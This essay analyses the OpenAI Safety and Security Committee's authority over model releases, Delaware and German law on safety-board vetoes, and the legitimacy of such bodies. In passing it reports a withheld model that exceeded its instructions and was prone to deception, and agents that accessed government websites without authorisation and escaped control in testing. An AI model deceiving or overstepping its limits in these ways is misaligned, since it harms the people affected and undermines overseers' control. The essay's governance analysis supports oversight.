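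OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI presented these as company decisions, so they are not evidence that the committee used its powers.

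### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the model tended to exceed its instructions and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

No known source shows that the SSC made this decision. CBS News attributes it to the company, and *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont) adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Both quote Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, but neither mentions the committee. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". The SSC's proceedings are confidential, so it may have asked questions or requested a delay without this becoming public. Management may equally have withdrawn the model before the committee's final review.

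The case still shows that OpenAI's executives will sometimes hold back a product without any known order from outside, even at a commercial cost. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after agents accessed government websites without authorisation. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". But a company that restrains itself can also change its mind. A safety board is most useful when management wants to go ahead, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case did not test the SSC in that situation.

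The launch of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September may have been a harder test. Сизов reports that the SSC has the final say on releases like this one. OpenAI was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, because the framework did not yet specify safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI treated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without first updating the framework, and had to work out safeguards as it went along. With no published standard to apply, the SSC would have had to rely on its own judgement. The public does not know what evidence the committee saw or whether it attached conditions.

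Jackson welcomes the decision on GPT-6.1 but raises a more basic objection, that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The SSC partly meets this objection because it answers to a charity with a public mission, but most of the charity's directors also help run the company.

### Part-time members, unknown staff and overlapping boards

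In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain questions whether the SSC can do its job. All the committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but had no chief executive. A committee like this can read a summary before a launch, but would struggle to check the underlying tests or follow months of decisions inside the company.

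The agreement with California requires OpenAI Group to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. If the SSC lacks help, the reason may therefore be that the nonprofit has not demanded it. But borrowed employees would still depend on OpenAI for their careers, which could make them reluctant to challenge its executives.

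Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics another reason for concern at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer suggests that he thinks of safety mainly as the company's job, but it does not show that he rejects the SSC's role, because the question was about research.

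The overlap between the boards is a more serious problem. When the report appeared, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The nonprofit can replace the company's directors, but most of its own directors would be voting on whether to replace themselves. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, and put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain adds that their companies are significant customers of OpenAI.

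OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, since directors who sit on the company's board will know more about its plans than outsiders would. But the SSC exists for cases in which safety and commercial success conflict. A director on both boards must put aside shareholders' interests when voting on a launch and then consider them when voting on the budget. The agreement requires annual training on these duties, which can help directors who forget which duty applies but does little about loyalty to the company.

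Directors of OpenAI Group also have to think about its other shareholders. Shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring, which makes such a vote difficult to win. Kolter does not face this pressure because he is not on the company's board.

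The 2025 statement also identifies a financial incentive within the nonprofit. The nonprofit holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. OpenAI says the arrangement ties the nonprofit's resources to the company's long-term value. A two-month delay to one model would probably have little effect on the warrant's value over 15 years, but a long pause that lost OpenAI its lead could greatly reduce it. The SSC would most need to disregard the warrant when deciding whether to impose such a pause.

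The undisclosed documents make all these criticisms harder to assess. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 resolution, explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision and say when the SSC has used its powers. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI is not known to have replied point by point, so the public has to judge the SSC mostly from Kolter's testimony and the text of the agreements.

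### What has changed since the report

OpenAI acted on one of the criticisms. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI under human control, to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. His appointment fulfilled the promise to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, calls the appointment the bare minimum because, by its count, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are not on the company's board.

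The effect on the SSC may be greater than that number suggests, because the committee had four members in late 2025 and one more independent expert could change its discussions considerably. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over the next three years. He said that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. He will know what to ask, but his appointment does not give the committee any staff to investigate the answers.

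Progress on the other promises is less clear. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but none is known to have appeared by early December. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no finished version is known. The existing text, from April 2025, does not reflect the SSC's place in the nonprofit or its agreed power to stop a deployment.

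On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. California accuses them of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

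Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement, so the case may never establish what the SSC's approval right means. But the nonprofit is now a defendant, and the court may examine what its directors knew and did. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he proves that, it would count heavily against the nonprofit's oversight. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

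## Legal ways to give a body the final say, and ways to take it back

A Delaware company can give a safety board a binding veto over releases, and the document that creates the veto largely determines how easily others can remove it. The strongest place for it is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document a company files with the state. A contract is easier to set up, and since 2024 Delaware has expressly allowed companies to make one with their shareholders. Whichever document the company chooses, management will have lawful ways around a refusal unless the drafters anticipate them.

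### Delaware's default rule

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives a company's board authority over the business, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. If the charter gives some of the board's powers to other people, they also take on the duties that go with those powers.

A company board can promise to follow a safety board's advice on launches, but a later majority can drop the promise. It is less clear whether the company board can bind itself and its successors by contract without changing the charter.

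Delaware's courts are wary of such contracts because shareholders lose protection if directors hand a decision to someone who doesn't share their duties. *The Delaware Way*, on the state's Delaware Corporate Law website, explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. Roughly, they must put the company's interests before their own and inform themselves before they decide.

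### The Moelis case

The leading case concerns an investment bank, Moelis & Company. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including the annual budget, new debts above $20 million, and the appointment or removal of senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, arguing that the agreement violated section 141(a).

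In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) rejected the bank's comparison of the 18 consent rights to commercial contracts. The bank had argued that every contract limits what a board can do, and that nobody considers it illegal for a company to agree to buy from only one supplier. Laster reasoned that commercial contracts do not raise a problem under section 141(a), but that an arrangement about who governs the company is invalid if it sits outside the charter and substantially prevents directors from using their own best judgement on management matters. Laster found that the consent rights, taken together, did so.

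A contract about AI releases could count as either commercial or governance. If a developer promises a hospital group that it will not install an updated model until the model passes the hospitals' tests, that is a commercial contract. A contract that gives a safety board a veto over every launch looks much more like governance, especially if, like the Moelis agreement, it has no end date, is not part of any purchase or loan, and gives the company board no way to terminate it.

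A court would then ask how much the veto takes away from the directors. The veto covers one subject, whereas Moelis had rights over 18, and Laster did not decide whether a smaller set would be lawful. But at a company whose main products are AI models, a veto over launches gives its holder control over much of the business. Delaware courts have also struck down restrictions on single decisions. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board let an appraiser set the terms of a share exchange within fixed limits, and the court held that the directors had to make the final decision themselves. The legislature later changed the rule for share valuations, but a safety board whose findings bind the directors is in much the same position as that appraiser.

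Limiting the safety board to a veto does not avoid the problem. The bank argued that its founder could only block decisions, but Laster answered that the directors would still be like managers who propose options for someone else to approve.

### What the appeal and section 122(18) changed

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling in January 2026 because the fund had sued too late. The fund had waited almost nine years, and the court applied a three-year limit, according to *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The judges held that the Moelis terms were at worst voidable, meaning effective until a court annuls them, because the bank could lawfully have put them in its charter. If the terms had been void, meaning they never had legal effect, the fund's delay would not have barred its challenge.

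The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the stockholder agreement's terms violated section 141(a). *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) describes the ruling as a bar on a belated "facial" challenge, which attacks the terms as written. A similar release contract would therefore bind the company unless a court set it aside. Shareholders who waited more than three years would probably be too late to attack its terms, but they might still object to how directors applied it to a particular launch.

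By then, Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) had already added section 122(18), which lets a company agree with current or prospective shareholders not to take certain actions without the consent of named "persons or bodies". The charter does not have to mention the agreement. According to the bill's text in LegiScan's *DE SB313* (2024), the change took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers older contracts, except in lawsuits that were already pending or complete. Because of that exception, the Supreme Court did not apply the new section to Moelis.

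The new section protects only contracts made with shareholders, in their capacity as shareholders, in return for something of value. But the body that gives consent may not have to be a shareholder. The Delaware Code provides that such bodies "may include" directors and shareholders, which does not appear to exclude others. A foundation could therefore buy a share and sign a contract that requires an independent safety board's consent for each release. OpenAI's contract on the SSC's approval right probably qualifies too, since the nonprofit is a large shareholder.

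A university or standards body that owns no shares would have to rely on the company's general power to make contracts. The General Assembly's synopsis of the bill confirms that companies can use this power to agree to the same kinds of terms. But only section 122(18) expressly overrides section 141(a), so Laster's distinction could still put a contract with an outsider at legal risk. The risk is greater if the outsider can act on the company's behalf, for example by ordering a launch, because the rules against delegating too much of the board's authority still apply to such powers.

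Section 122(18) also leaves directors' duties in place. Directors can breach those duties by signing a bad contract, and must consider them again when deciding whether to perform or break it. A court can set the contract aside if the other party knowingly helped the directors breach their duties. If the company breaks a valid contract, the section allows remedies against the company but not against its directors personally.

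### Five routes compared

The table compares the main ways to give a safety board its power. The first four assume a Delaware company.

| Route | Who can create it | Who can amend it | Who can sue to enforce it | Duties of the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Company board | Company board, unless the charter protects the committee | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf | Directors' duties of loyalty and care |
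| Charter provision | Founders, or later the company board and shareholders | Company board and shareholders, plus anyone whose consent the charter requires | Shareholders and, in some cases, the attorney general | Those stated in the charter; otherwise unsettled |
| Special class of share | Founders or shareholders through the charter, or the company board if the charter lets it issue new classes | Company board and shareholders, with the holder's consent if the terms require it | The holder | Duties to the holder's own organisation, plus duties to other shareholders if the holder controls the company |
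| Contract with a nonprofit or trust | Company board and the other party | Both parties together | The nonprofit or trust | Duties to the charity's mission or the trust's purpose |
| Statute | Legislature | Legislature | Whoever the statute names, usually a public authority | Those set by the statute |

A board committee is the quickest to create and usually the easiest to abolish. All its members must be directors, so outside experts can serve on it only by joining the board. The committee can exercise almost all of the board's powers, but the majority that created it can normally take them back. The charter can make this harder by giving some directors extra votes on particular matters. For example, if three of a board's seven directors were safety experts, giving each of them two votes on releases and on changes to the committee would let them outvote the other directors six to four.

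A charter can give power to people who are not directors. Laster cites *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter that let a company's general counsel resolve board deadlocks. Lawyers had wondered whether some board powers were so central that even a charter could not restrict them, at least unless the recipient took on directors' duties. In June 2026 Laster concluded that the Supreme Court's Moelis ruling had implicitly rejected this idea, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026).

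That helps anyone who wants to put a release veto in a charter, but it leaves the safety board's duties unclear. Section 141(a) transfers duties along with powers, but a body that can only refuse releases may not be managing the company. The charter should therefore state what the members must consider. If it makes them weigh shareholders' profits against public safety, as directors of a public benefit corporation do, they may have to approve launches that a body concerned only with safety would refuse.

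A safety board created by charter may also be unable to enforce its own veto. If the charter denies the company the power to release a model without the safety board's consent, section 124 lets a shareholder or Delaware's attorney general, but not an outside body, ask a court to stop an unauthorised release. The simplest solution is for the safety board, or a foundation that supports it, to own a share in the company.

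A company can build this solution into its charter by issuing a special class of share. Laster pointed out that the bank could have given its founder most of his rights through a single "golden share". Its board could already issue new preferred shares, whose terms automatically become part of the charter. Anthropic's LTBT also holds a special class of shares, but they carry no veto over launches.

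Investors already use shares to obtain vetoes. Alcon Research held preferred stock in Aurion Biotech, along with rights to name directors and to consent to major decisions. A minority shareholder brought a $700 million lawsuit over Alcon's growing control, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the entire suit in June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses $700 Million Derivative Suit*. Delaware law generally lets shareholders vote in their own interest unless they control the company. A foundation with a veto only over releases would have a good argument that it does not control the company, but a weaker one if it also elected most of the directors.

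A developer can contract with a nonprofit or trust without a shareholder vote, and the safety board can be part of that nonprofit or trust. A Delaware nonprofit without shareholders can use its charter to replace the usual board structure, so safety experts could run the nonprofit. They would owe their duties to its mission and would not have to consider the developer's profits.

The company board may ask for the power to override the safety board in return. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement over founders' consent rights at an insurance company. The new terms let the company's board act without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its duties to the company and its shareholders require it. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and they can challenge its reasoning in court. In a release contract, the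 same clause would let the company board launch despite the safety board's refusal if, for instance, it reasonably concluded that its duties required a launch to prevent insolvency. This exception would make the contract easier to defend, but the safety board's authority would no longer be exclusive.

A contract would be of limited use if a developer could break it and just pay damages, but a recent case about a video game suggests that courts may also restore the control that the contract granted. The publisher Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds under a contract that left the studio's managers in operational control. Krafton then dismissed three executives and took control while trying to avoid a $250 million payment to the sellers, according to *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger). In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery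 reinstated the studio's chief executive and let him decide when to release its game *Subnautica 2* in early access. Kotaku reported that the court also declared the board resolution behind the dismissals ineffective to the extent that it infringed his right of control.

The contract therefore prevailed over a board resolution, even on the timing of a product release. But the contract was part of the sale of a business, and the sellers had a lot of money at stake. A court might be less willing to enforce a veto held by a body that paid little for it. The judgment also came more than eight months after the resolution, whereas a safety board would need an order before the launch.

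A statute is the only route that the company and its shareholders cannot undo. Delaware's legislature could write a safety board into the state's corporation law, but this would not bind companies incorporated elsewhere, and Delaware companies might reincorporate in another state. A safety law that applied to every developer selling in a state would be harder to escape. A legislature could also give the public or the attorney general a right to sue, which is difficult to do by private contract.

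### The German alternative

German company law leaves less room for an outside safety board. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, which covers most large listed German firms, makes the management board responsible for running the business. A separate supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers. Section 111(4) prohibits the company from transferring management to the supervisory board, but requires the company's articles or the supervisory board to list types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent. That list could include releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

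The supervisory board would then have a veto, but not exclusive authority. If it refuses consent, the management board can ask the shareholders to approve the release, which requires at least three quarters of the votes cast. The articles cannot change this threshold. The management board must normally call the meeting at least 30 days ahead, so this override is too slow for a launch planned for the following week.

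A German company also cannot give this statutory consent right to an independent body of experts. The experts would need seats on the supervisory board, where employees also have seats at many larger companies. Even then, if managers ignored a veto and sold access to a model, the contracts with customers would generally be valid, although the managers could be personally liable to the company.

A developer incorporated in Delaware can choose who holds the veto and leave out any override, but it must draft the protections itself. German law gives managers a right to appeal to shareholders, which the supervisory board cannot remove even if it considers a launch catastrophic.

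### How management could get round a refusal

Suppose again that a developer plans to launch a model on 1 June, and that the safety board wants two more months of work on the safeguards. The developer is a Delaware company whose charter requires the safety board's consent to every release. A foundation holds a golden share, and its contract with the company contains the same requirement. The safety board refuses consent, but management still wants to launch.

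If the company board appoints the safety board's members, it can replace those who voted no, or add enough new members to outvote them, and apply again the next day. The charter can prevent this by letting the foundation appoint the members, fixing the number of seats, and allowing removal during a term only for serious misconduct. Members who are also company directors are harder to protect, because shareholders can normally remove directors without cause. Laster notes that a charter cannot give directors permanent tenure. But if a class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so the foundation should elect any safety directors through its golden share.

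Management could instead ask shareholders to delete the veto from the charter. The contract might not survive this, because section 122(18) makes its terms unenforceable where they conflict with the charter. The charter should therefore require the foundation's consent to any amendment that affects the safety board, and the contract should prohibit the company from proposing such an amendment without that consent. The foundation might still give up the veto for money. Its governing documents can forbid that, and if it is a charity, the attorney general may be able to intervene.

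A merger is a less obvious way to remove the veto. In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court blocked a company from using a charter amendment to cancel dividends it owed preferred shareholders. Four years later, it allowed another company to do much the same through a merger. A developer could likewise merge with a shell company whose charter contains no safety board. Laster observes that a properly drafted charter can give a class of shares a valid vote on mergers. The golden share should carry a vote on both mergers and moves to another state.

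If the rules require express consent, cutting the safety board's funds would not by itself permit a launch. But if silence counts as consent after, say, 14 days, management could leave the members without staff and wait out the deadline. The charter should therefore treat silence as a refusal. The contract can also require the company to pay a fixed annual budget in advance, including money for independent lawyers, since a safety board that cannot afford to sue may be unable to defend its decision.

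Management might also claim that the launch is not a release. It could call the model a research preview, offer it only to "trusted partners", or present it as an update to a model that the safety board has already approved. A definition based on who gains access is harder to avoid than one based on the product's name. Such a definition could cover any use outside a named testing team, including internal deployment, and any later version with greater capabilities or fewer safeguards. Drafters cannot foresee every case, so the rules should also specify who decides whether something counts as a release. If management decides, it can narrow the veto by classifying a launch as something else.

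Finally, the company could transfer the model to an affiliate that never agreed to the veto, such as a subsidiary, a joint venture or a new company with the same owners. The Moelis agreement addressed this problem by applying several of its restrictions to the bank's subsidiaries and controlled affiliates. A release contract can do the same, and can also prohibit the company from selling, licensing or copying the model's weights to anyone who has not accepted the safety board's authority. An independent partner that already has a licence is harder to bind because it would have to agree to the new terms, so the developer needs to include the veto in partners' licences from the start.

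These protections are useful only if someone can enforce them in time. The contract should require management to notify the foundation at least ten business days before any launch, and allow the foundation to seek an immediate court order. Even for a hosted model, customer contracts would be hard to undo after launch, because section 124 lets a court set aside a contract that exceeds the company's powers only if all the parties to it are before the court. That would be impractical with thousands of customers.

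## What could make the body's authority legitimate

A safety board can hold a valid veto under Delaware law and still give outsiders no reason to respect its decisions. The people who will use a model, or suffer from its misuse, did not agree to the company's charter. Their acceptance matters most when the board approves a launch, because the board is then accepting a risk on their behalf. A refusal can deprive people of a useful medical or security tool, but it is easier to justify because a company is normally free to keep its own product off the market.

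Legitimacy can mean that people have good reason to accept a body's decisions even when they disagree, or that they actually accept them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the second sense, a widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since the public could support a reckless safety board or distrust a careful one.

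In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that people who consider a government legitimate feel obliged to comply even when a policy hurts them and they could easily evade it. Executives who considered a safety board legitimate would be less likely to evade it by relabeling a launch or moving a model to an affiliate. Scharpf adds that a decision needs more justification the more it interferes with interests people care about. Permanently withholding a model that could speed up drug research would therefore need far more justification than delaying a minor update by two weeks.

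Scharpf traces democratic legitimacy to two sources. Input legitimacy comes from responding to what the governed want, and output legitimacy from solving their problems effectively. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the decision-making process between input and output. A safety board could appeal to all three, through representation, good results and fair procedure, as well as to its legal authorisation and expertise.

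### Lawful authorisation and expertise

The legal argument is that a company's owners may choose not to sell a product, so they may also let someone else make that choice. The chief executive who would otherwise decide is also unelected. Fortune (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Moving the decision to a safety board therefore gives private individuals no new power over the public.

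The main objection is that shareholders can authorise the safety board to act for the company but not for anyone else. A release can expose millions of people who own no shares to new kinds of cyberattack. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets out a scale for rating AI governance arrangements, with the lowest grade for legitimacy reserved for private actors that exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. If release decisions count as quasi-governmental, a safety board created only by charter would get that grade, as would a chief executive who made the same decisions.

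Expertise is another reason to defer. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, acknowledges that developers often see a model's dangers before its users do and know more about how to test for them. Wang mainly argues that businesses using AI should have the final say over what it does in their own operations, because they bear the consequences, but accepts that strong authority close to the developer is still justified for controlling the most dangerous capabilities. A safety board with access to the developer's evidence could claim the same advantage without sharing management's interest in launching the model.

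Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has the strongest reply to the argument that expertise justifies the board's authority. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he points out that experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. Expertise is a reason to listen to a safety board, but it does not show that the board should decide. Suppose its members estimate that a launch would raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1% to 2%. Their training helps them make that estimate, but not decide whether faster medical research is worth the extra risk.

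### Fair procedure

People may accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, lists efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness as marks of a good process. A safety board reviewing a launch could publish its criteria before testing starts, hear from management and outside critics, and explain its decision in plain language. It could also promise to reconsider the decision by a fixed date if new evidence appears.

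Abiri cites some evidence from the psychologist Tom Tyler that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities give reasons they can understand. Abiri recommends public rulebooks, a record of changes to the rules, and impartial review that can correct both a decision and the rule behind it.

A fair process does not justify giving power to these particular people. Abiri makes this objection to private bodies that imitate courts, including Meta's Oversight Board, arguing that their procedures may improve individual decisions but do not give them public authorisation. A process can also be mostly for show. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research into organisations that adopt respectable structures while carrying on as before. A safety board that always received its evidence the night before a launch would be an example, however good its written rules.

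Secrecy is another difficulty, because fully explaining a refusal might reveal to attackers what the model can do. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, criticises bank supervision on similar grounds, because supervisors say they cannot publish a bank's condition, which leaves legislators unable to judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime, a description that also fits OpenAI's SSC, whose proceedings are confidential. As a compromise, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest telling the public that a decision was made, who made it and whether anyone challenged it, while the evidence stays with the supervisor. That would make it harder to hide an overruled warning, but outsiders still could not tell whether the decision was right.

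### Representation and good results

The case for representation is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. A safety board could reserve seats for hospitals, power grid operators and consumer groups. Staff representation raises separate questions about employees' own interests.

Scharpf's work suggests the strongest objection to appointing representatives of affected groups. He argues that majority rule is legitimate only within a demos, a group of people who form a political community. The users and potential victims of an AI model live in dozens of countries and have no common electorate. If the company or a foundation picks someone to speak for patients, for example, patients cannot vote that person out. Representatives would still bring the safety board information that AI researchers lack, but they could not claim the public's consent.

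A safety board might instead ask people to judge it by its results. Scharpf notes that this output legitimacy is a traditional justification for courts, central banks and regulators that political majorities cannot easily interfere with. If a safety board prevented disasters without holding back much useful technology, the public might not care how its members were chosen.

The results of a release decision are hard to observe. If the safety board blocks a model and no attack follows, nobody knows whether there would have been one, and patients the model might have helped do not know what they missed. Counting refusals does not solve the problem because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, frequent interventions can reflect either vigilant oversight or poor safety work earlier on. Judging members only by disasters would also encourage them to refuse too much. The paper compares this to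 surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients, and proposes judging each decision by whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

Tucker argues that a system of government needs legitimacy to survive its inevitable failures. A safety board that relied on its record alone would lose its claim to authority after its first serious mistake. Scharpf does not think success on one dimension of legitimacy can fully make up for failure on another. Schmidt is more hopeful that the dimensions can reinforce each other, for example if consultation leads to better rules. On either view, a safety board still needs public authorisation, even if its judgement is good.

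### Tucker's seven tests

Tucker defines an independent agency as one that elected politicians do not control from day to day. He thinks legislators in a democracy should delegate a policy to such an agency only if it meets all seven of his conditions, and only after wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions from his book.

Tucker wrote the tests for public agencies, so a private safety board that fails one is not necessarily illegitimate. The tests still show which parts of a release decision are suitable for unelected experts. The table applies them to a power over every release and to a veto limited to models that could help someone build mass-casualty weapons. Tucker did not write about AI releases, so the verdicts are a judgement based on the reasons below.

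| Tucker's test | Power over every release | Veto limited to mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Fails | Passes |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Fails | Passes |
| There is a problem of credible commitment | Passes | Passes |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Fails for now | Doubtful |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power | Fails | Mostly passes |
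| The legislature can oversee the agency | Fails | Fails without a statute |
| Public esteem can help bind officials to the goal | Passes only if decisions are public | Passes only if decisions are public |

An instruction to release only models that are "safe enough" does not specify a goal. Tucker makes the same complaint about the US Environmental Protection Agency's duty to protect health with an "adequate margin of safety". A rule against releasing any model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon is more precise, and reviewers could later check how the safety board applied it.

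Public preferences are also clearer on weapons. Tucker observes that nobody seriously calls for more financial crises, whereas environmental policy divides the public. Similarly, hardly anyone wants more biological attacks, but people disagree about how fast companies should release AI in general. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling earlier AI safety measures, but by May 2026 it was considering government review of models before release.

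The commitment test provides the best argument for a safety board. A government may promise low inflation and then be tempted to boost the economy before an election. An independent central bank makes the promise more believable because its officials do not need votes. An AI developer can likewise promise caution years in advance and then be tempted to break that promise when its model is finished and a rival has set a launch date. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) gives an example from another part of the business. Altman described advertising as "a last resort" in 2024, and OpenAI announced personalised ads in January 2026. A safety promise would be harder to drop if people who gain nothing from a launch held a veto. Tucker does not consider this argument sufficient by itself, because almost every part of government has trouble keeping its promises.

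The fourth test is whether the agency's tools will work. Refusing a release keeps one company's model off the market but does not stop a rival from releasing something similar. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also often inconclusive. Tucker also wants a community of outside experts who can assess the agency. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of AI computing power. Even METR, the nonprofit evaluator, receives computing credits from AI companies it works with.

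The most serious objection to a general power over releases is that the body would have to make choices about values and political power. Suppose a model can find software flaws that others have missed. Giving it first to American banks would protect them before foreign hospitals, while keeping it inside the company would increase the developer's power. Tucker would leave such choices to elected politicians. A veto limited to mass-casualty weapons would involve fewer such choices, although it could still delay medical research that depends on the same biological knowledge.

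Legislative oversight is missing from both versions. Tucker wants legislators to check how well an agency does its job and, separately, whether the arrangement still makes sense. No legislature does this for a private safety board. California's attorney general must receive notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but that does not amount to regular oversight of its decisions.

The final test is whether officials earn respect by pursuing the agency's goal, which makes them more likely to pursue it. Scientists on a safety board may well care about their reputations, but the public cannot credit or blame them for decisions it never hears about, so meeting this test depends on publicity.

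Tucker distinguishes bodies that could meet his conditions after reform from bodies that never could. A body with a narrow veto could probably be reformed, because a legislature could define the veto's purpose and require regular reports. Reports would not make a general power over releases legitimate, because the safety board would still be making major choices about society's values.

### The comparison with independent agencies and central banks

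In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposes that AI developers copy the protections of bodies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot dismiss them without cause, and the bank does not depend on Congress for its budget. These protections keep a president from using the bank to win elections, and Caputo sees a similar danger when a chief executive controls the people who assess a model's safety.

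Caputo's example was OpenAI, where management consulted the board but appointed the Safety Advisory Group itself. The group's members changed yearly and had no stated protection from dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on information from people he had chosen. Caputo would require the board to ratify appointments, protect members from removal, and set aside safety funding that did not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise help deliver AI's benefits.

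Tucker considers a body independent only if its members have job security, it controls its own policy tools, and politicians do not renegotiate its budget every year. By this standard the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Caputo uses as an example, was never fully independent, because Congress sets its budget annually. A safety board would have the same weakness if management approved its spending each year, even if management could not dismiss its members.

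The more basic limit of the comparison is that legislatures create independent agencies. Scharpf explains that legislation usually sets an agency's purpose and the means it may use, and that ordinary legislation can reverse the agency's choices or end its independence. The European Central Bank is better protected, because changing its mandate would require the agreement of every EU member state, but elected governments negotiated that mandate. Independence protects the bank's pursuit of a publicly chosen goal, whereas a private safety board would pursue a goal chosen by a company. Caputo accepts the point and says that democratic oversight would still serve humanity better than internal rules.

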